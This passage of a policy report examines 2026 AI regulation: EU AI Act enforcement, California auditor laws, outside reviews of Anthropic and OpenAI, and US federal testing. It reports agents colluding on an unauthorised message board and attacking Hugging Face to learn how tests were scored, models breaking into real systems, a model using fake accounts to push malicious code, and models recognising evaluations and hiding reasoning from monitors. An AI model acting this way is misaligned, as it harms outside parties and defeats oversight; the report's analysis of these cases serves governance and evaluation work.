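The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue.

A power to delay a release is harder to justify on the same evidence. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. To prevent a similar attack, a state would have to regulate how developers contain and monitor models during development. SB 53 already requires a developer's framework to address internal use, but it lets the developer decide what to promise.

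## The EU's first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the European Commission could punish a developer for ignoring them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power, which it exercises through its AI Office, to demand information, test a model, order a developer to change or withdraw it, and impose fines. By early December it had demanded information from more than 30 companies and had not announced using any of the other powers.

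### What the Commission can do

The Commission's mildest power is to request information under *Article 91*. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It must set a deadline and warn of fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If a provider doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the provider for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

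*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model, after consulting the AI Board of member-state representatives, if the answers it got under Article 91 were insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, goes much further. It lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did, because a developer could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model to pass.

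The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any model provider in at least the past 12 months. Many experienced evaluators learned the job by working with developers, so a strict reading could exclude much of a small profession.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has given it serious grounds for concern. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before it closes the matter. The Commission settles competition cases in a similar way. For a single company, this could make a promise binding much faster than a standard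 or a new law would.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is thousands of times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

A fine would take time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives some idea of how long the process could take. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the main duties taking effect, and fined it €120 million two years later, enough time for a frontier developer to release several generations of models.

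### Alerts and complaints

The Commission also gets advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Office can respond with an evaluation. The Commission lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped chair the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter, among the panel's members.

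According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission had meant to rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But it did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert.

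The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels that the AI Office has opened. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises, companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider, and people who work with providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. This tool may matter most for frontier models, because much of the evidence is inside the companies, as it was at the defence contractor MORSECORP. But many employees of frontier developers work in the United States, where the EU would struggle to protect them from retaliation.

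### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This is the best available date because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Some coverage suggests 26 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv.

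Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. They went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

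The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It asked how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how they monitored its use after release, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how much access they gave outside evaluators. The code of practice requires outside testing, with exceptions, so the answers should show how often developers rely on those exceptions.

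The Commission did not send requests to every provider. Virkkunen said this was because it had already been in close dialogue with some. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough. This approach saves staff time and may encourage companies to be open. But a company with a serious incident could avoid a formal request for longer than one that had only failed to answer the Commission's emails. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was in the first batch.

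### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public, according to Foo (2026). The officials were in a better position to know, so Benifei's complaint probably applies only to Parliament and the public.

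It was also unclear whether OpenAI had reported a later incident promptly. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September Regnier said it was time for the companies to "get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

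On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had found their voluntary documents insufficient and had sent them requests for information, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Office had to take this step before it could test their models for compliance, because Article 92 requires it to have gathered information under Article 91 first, and gaps in voluntary documents don't meet that requirement.

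The Commission asked for more information in November. According to a Commission spokesperson, whose account is summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This is relevant to the code of practice because a developer that can't tell what its model is doing may not know that it has an incident to report.

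It is unclear whether the November questions were a formal request, and the answers are not public. About four months after the first disclosures, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on these incidents, because they happened during tests and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

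The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 55 would have little effect if everything before release were exempt, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could reply that it never meant its agents to leave the test environment.

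*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, both from OpenAI and one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption would not cover tests of it, which would narrow the dispute. The question would still matter for other models, and only the EU's courts can settle it.

### Staff and money

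In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. A few weeks later, Stan gave the unit's size as 36. The figures may cover different posts, but both are small for the task. The unit has to assess safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports from some of the world's richest companies, and now also their answers to its requests.

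The AI Omnibus also gave the Office responsibility for AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The non-profit Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the safety unit's current size.

The Office can draw on some outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, and the European Commission says part of the tender covers evaluating AI agents. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing, and it gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These arrangements could supply enough people for a few evaluations, but they would be stretched if the Office tried to check every major release.

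### Relying on developers' declarations

In November, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for instance about training compute and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

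The description is mostly accurate, because a developer reports its own training compute, sets its own risk limits and writes the report that justifies releasing the model.

Article 91 makes these declarations somewhat more reliable because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but someone first has to discover that the answer is misleading. The Commission already has most of the legal power it needs to check answers. With a model's weights and the same test software, its evaluators could repeat a developer's test and compare the results. Verifying training compute would be harder, because a finished model doesn't contain a reliable record of how much was used. The letter's demand for more capacity therefore seems more justified than a demand for new powers would be.

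The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in an October speech that the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. The Commission's preference for dialogue has a practical justification, since a company may explain more to a supervisor that isn't yet building a case against it. But the dialogues are private, so nobody outside can judge whether they have changed anything.

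Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies that favour industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Such standards could make declarations more precise and easier to compare. They would not resolve the letter's objection, because developers would still be declaring their own compliance with standards they had helped to write.

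### Could the Commission run the cyberattack test?

Article 92 would let the Commission do the testing half of the example proposal itself. It could appoint outside evaluators, get them the same access the developer's employees have, and have them test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. The evaluators would report to an authority that can restrict the model's release.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases without first opening formal proceedings. The Commission must point to a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and to initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A model's ability to attack a network is not in itself a breach, so the Commission would also have to show a failing by the provider, such as inadequate safeguards. The provider might argue in court that the Commission can't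 give itself this power in a regulation about procedure. The provider could also rely on the exemption for testing to refuse access to an unreleased model.

Time is another constraint. The AI Office should learn of a new model when its training crosses the compute threshold, which could leave the Office weeks or months to prepare. It must then consult the AI Board, which met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March. OpenAI released its last two frontier models closer together than those two meetings, so the Office would need to consult the Board between meetings to keep up.

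The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model. The closest step has been ENISA's testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was under way by 10 September, a week after Astra's release. The companies seem to have given ENISA access voluntarily. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May, according to the American radio station KFGO, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model by June. ENISA can report its findings to the Commission but cannot itself delay a release.

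## Who may audit a frontier developer, and what an audit can show, 2026

From 2028 Illinois will make large developers hire an outside auditor every year, but it keeps no list of qualified auditors. In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one.

By then a few outside researchers had used internal access to examine Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms agreed with each company. Their reports are the best evidence so far of what a compulsory audit could find.

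### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 expressly leaves developers free to release a model without an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

SB 813 creates the official title "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for the title, what they must show and how they can lose it. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free of control by the companies they assess. When deciding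 whether to withdraw the title, it must consider problems such as false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

The agency therefore sets criteria for auditors, but no one has to set a safety standard for models. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each organisation then uses the methods it proposed and summarises them once a year for the agency and the legislature. An organisation with a weak cyberattack test could keep the title as long as the agency accepted its methods.

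AB 1405 applies to anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", which it defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor registers by supplying its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits under and a description of its procedures. The agency doesn't have to check an auditor's competence, although it can add professional standards by regulation.

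The definition is narrower than the general ban on unregistered AI audits that the Transparency Coalition describes. An evaluator who tests whether a model can break into a network is measuring the model, not the developer's internal controls, so groups like SecureBio could probably continue without registering. METR's reviews are harder to classify. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so reviewing the controls in a framework might count as auditing compliance with state law.

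AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence than the Illinois law. An auditor can't audit anything that it materially designed, built or operated for the client. It can't assign anyone who had a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months, and the people doing the audit can't look for work with the client until they finish. In its report, the auditor must state what it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. But the report goes to the client, and the act doesn't require the client to publish it or send it to the state.

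Licensed accountants also have to register, but they satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but those standards were not written for judging whether a model can attack a network.

The act sets no fines. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

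### What the legislature removed

SB 813 started in March 2025 as a bill to protect developers from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence to liability, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

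The committee warned that immunity makes companies less careful and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. It also pointed out that the private bodies would have audited their own independence. The case for certification came largely from the bill's sponsor, Fathom, a prospective certifier that told the committee it was one of only a handful of organisations with the necessary expertise.

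Under the original bill, every certificate gave the same legal protection, so developers would have wanted the one that was easiest to get. Better auditors alone would not have solved this problem, because an honest certifier with a difficult test would have lost clients to a more lenient one unless the attorney general stepped in.

Later drafts gave the state a larger role. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a new state commission would have chosen the verification bodies, which would still have certified models. By June 2026, the bill would also have had the commission publish two kinds of standard for AI systems, one for meeting the legal minimum and one for going well beyond it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no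 seven commissioners could know enough about every field from health care to cybersecurity.

The final law has no commission, no certificates for models and no defence to liability. The Senate approved it by 37 votes to 0, after approving an earlier version by 31 to 7.

In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that it missed the danger. This gives developers a reason to pay for a good audit, because a superficial one is less likely to persuade a court.

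Legislators weakened AB 1405 too. An earlier draft would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final act lets an auditor negotiate for a job with the client as soon as the audit is over.

### Virginia's study of licensing

In 2026 Virginia passed HB 797, which requires the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state could license independent verification organisations and to recommend legislation. An existing agency or a new one could issue the licences. The Transparency Coalition, which has testified for California's audit bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

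A licence could do more than California's registry, because the state could refuse an auditor that lacked the necessary skills. The state would first have to decide how to test those skills, and California has given its agency until 2028 to work out something similar. If several states license auditors separately, a small evaluation group may need a licence from each before it can audit one national developer. A federal licence would avoid that, and members of Congress have drafted one.

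### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a much broader audit than the one California defines. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They would need access to model internals and to records of training and computing use.

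The proposal uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Some of the limits in the table follow from what the proposal reserves for higher levels.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit could establish | What it could not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Whether a particular system has certain properties | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks well |
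| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How serious the company-level risks are | Whether the company has hidden something |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and checks more systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | That no significant deception took place |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead | That the company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters | That the company and the auditor are not both mistaken |

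Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible, so if a law required proof against deception today, no auditor could supply it.

Readers who know that an audit reached only AAL-1 can avoid treating it as a verdict on the company. The scale would also help legislators, since the Illinois law gives auditors the materials "reasonably necessary" for an audit but doesn't specify how much confidence the audit should provide. A legislature could require a specific level and leave the methods to auditors.

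Even AAL-4 mostly addresses dishonesty by the developer. A developer that is completely open with its auditor can still be wrong about its own model, especially if the model behaves differently during tests.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with different amounts of access. In May 2026 it published a review of the February report's argument that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). It also published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. Even without legal power, the reviewers could get the company to improve its argument.

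The October review covered a different danger, that a model might pursue aims of its own in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic argued that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophe from this was low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

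An audit that reported only whether the conclusion was right would have hidden this disagreement. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may not stay low when Anthropic builds a more capable one. The finding should therefore expire when the next major model is built, whereas a finding that the safeguards worked might have lasted longer.

The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, but it changed their view of one safeguard, monitoring. The report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions.

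Since mid-October, a six-member METR team has had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own employees, along with company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

More access has not always produced a clearer answer. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations remained uncertain. Even an auditor with full access may therefore report a range of possibilities when a regulator wants a yes or no.

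Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered in August, while collecting material to share with METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It might have found the missed transcripts even without the outside review.

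### The investigation at OpenAI

In August, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site at OpenAI.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the report, the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

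Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but working out why the agents had attacked required access to OpenAI's records. The reason matters for prevention because a developer that assumed the attack was meant to get the answers might only hide the answers better, which would not stop agents from attacking to find out how they were being graded.

Three people working for six days could answer only some questions, and they concentrated on what the agents did and why. California is now suing OpenAI, partly over whether the company broke its own policies. A compulsory investigation after a serious incident would need to cover the developer's decisions as well as the agents' actions, and to have access that did not depend on the developer's consent.

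### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which is the behaviour evaluators want to predict. Anthropic lists this among the limitations in its August risk report and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Audit results can be hard to interpret, as a British test shows. In a cybersecurity exercise, the AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

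Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. The cause matters to a regulator because only better training would make the models safer outside the test.

In December 2026 the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model can consider this possibility and carry on as before, so the figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour. But it leaves evaluators very few runs in which they could observe the model showing no suspicion.

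The possible effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and b its rate when it does not. Then

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs (s = 96%), the measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.4%, which is 25 times too low. In 200 runs, there would be about a 45% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Evaluators could look only at the runs in which the model suspects nothing, but they would have about eight, and those might be unusual in other ways.

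Evaluators also often learn what a model suspects by reading its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. The same December report found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse. In all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that wrongly believes it is attacking a simulated company may do things it would refuse to do to a real one.

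### What this means for a law based on tests

A law should give more weight to a test that reveals a danger than to one that doesn't. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has that ability, whether or not it detected the test, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have held back. The example proposal would work best if a successful attack could delay the release but a failed one did not automatically clear it. Before clearing a model, evaluators should have to show how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, for instance by training it further on similar tasks.

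Rules based on tests of how a model tends to behave need more caution. A statute that allowed release below a certain rate of misbehaviour would reward a developer whose model was good at spotting tests, even if nobody intended this. Legislators could require developers to publish how often the model suspected a test alongside the result. They could also require checks of internal records from real work, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic's second search shows that a developer can screen hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. But a company that searches its own records could miss things or leave them out.

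Some safeguards can be audited without relying on the model's behaviour. An auditor can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, who can switch off the monitoring, and whether staff investigate its alerts. Checking the connection before testing could have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. Such checks are a good reason to combine audits with evaluations, because a model that fools the evaluators can't change how the company set up its network.

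### Paying for audits and keeping them independent

Some of the people who argue for more auditing work for organisations that could profit from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from AIUC, which certifies AI agents, and UL Solutions, a large testing and certification company. Fathom hoped to become a certifier when it sponsored SB 813. Trade associations whose members would have to undergo the audits make the opposite argument, that capable auditors barely exist. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but a legislature should look for evidence from people with less at stake.

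The hardest problem to fix is that the client usually pays the auditor. SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. An auditor could still go easy on a client to keep its business next year. Anthropic, itself a potential client, has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the client. Pooled funding would help most if someone other than the developer also chose the auditor, because an auditor that needs the developer to choose it has much the same incentive to go easy.

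Conflicts of interest also arise when staff move between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, but AB 1405 has one only for people who move from a developer to an auditor. California could restore the 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with former clients. The ban would make auditors harder to recruit, since developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and some experts would refuse to audit if it limited their next job.

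The shortage of auditors makes the other problems harder to solve. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" when they opposed AB 1405. They had an interest in saying so, but Fathom also estimates that only a handful of organisations are qualified. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at several levels and by speciality, and letting small groups combine their skills. An accounting firm could then check governance records while a specialist group tested the model.

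Registration could add to the shortage if the fees are high. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the act would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit might not. The act caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge small groups less.

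Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, because an audit report could help a rival or a thief. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on company premises, and giving the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators. METR's terms with Anthropic also help protect readers by letting METR disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A law could make these disclosures a minimum for every audit. It could also require the unredacted report to go to a public authority, which neither AB 1405 nor METR's arrangement does.

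An audit can be too narrow to be useful even if the auditor is independent and well paid. AB 1405 covers controls needed to comply with state law, so an auditor has little to check if the developer's framework makes few commitments. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and compare a company with best practice in its industry. They would also require new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

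A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would require evaluators to publish whether they disagreed with the developer's own estimate of the risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. METR answered that question in October, but an auditor in Illinois would have to consider it only if the developer's estimate was wrong enough to be misleading.

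## The US federal government from voluntary testing to the White House accord, 2023 to 2026

No federal law requires an American developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order required the largest developers to report their safety test results to the government. Since then the government has mostly relied on agreements with individual companies. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House and promised to hire outside auditors.

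### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

President Joe Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security for the model weights, and their red-team test results. The order set no pass mark and gave nobody the power to delay a release, so a developer could report an alarming result and still release the model.

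A president can create duties for companies by executive order only under a power that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished it when Donald Trump took office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The order's 10^26 threshold survives because California, New York and Illinois put it in their own laws.

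### CAISSI, the federal testing centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn it joined its British counterpart in testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that publicly known techniques got past most of the built-in safeguards it tested. The institutes published this four weeks after the model went on sale, and the US institute had no power to make Anthropic delay the release.

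In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and foreign models. Three months later it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre could run this test without permission because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

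It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The centre hired a director in April 2026 who was gone within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs it as well. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

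The same story's main news came from two former officials, who said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

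Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISSI was never very independent, since it already answered to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. Ending publication may do more harm than the new reporting line, because nobody outside government can tell whether officials have softened an unpublished report.

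ABC News compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The agency can also order recalls. It can buy the cars it tests from dealers, but the centre can't buy a model that its developer hasn't released.

### Testing before release under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and security. O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026) that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because of concerns about a similar policy. Much of the final order is about defending computer systems. It includes an instruction to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to harden government and private systems (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). It also provides for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified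 benchmarks for AI models (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order led to a voluntary framework for testing models before release, which officials discussed with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The framework includes a classified threshold. This account comes from a personal blog, and better evidence is scarce because the government had not published the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to release it.

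Thirty days is about the same as the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for outside evaluators. But "up to" 30 days could mean only two. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also can't tell whether an untested model was supposed to be tested.

The framework gives the example proposal a possible tester that has access to secret information about real attacks, which private evaluators mostly lack. But it doesn't give that tester a way to delay the release. A company that disliked the result could go ahead anyway, and the public might never learn that the test took place.

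### The accord of 29 September

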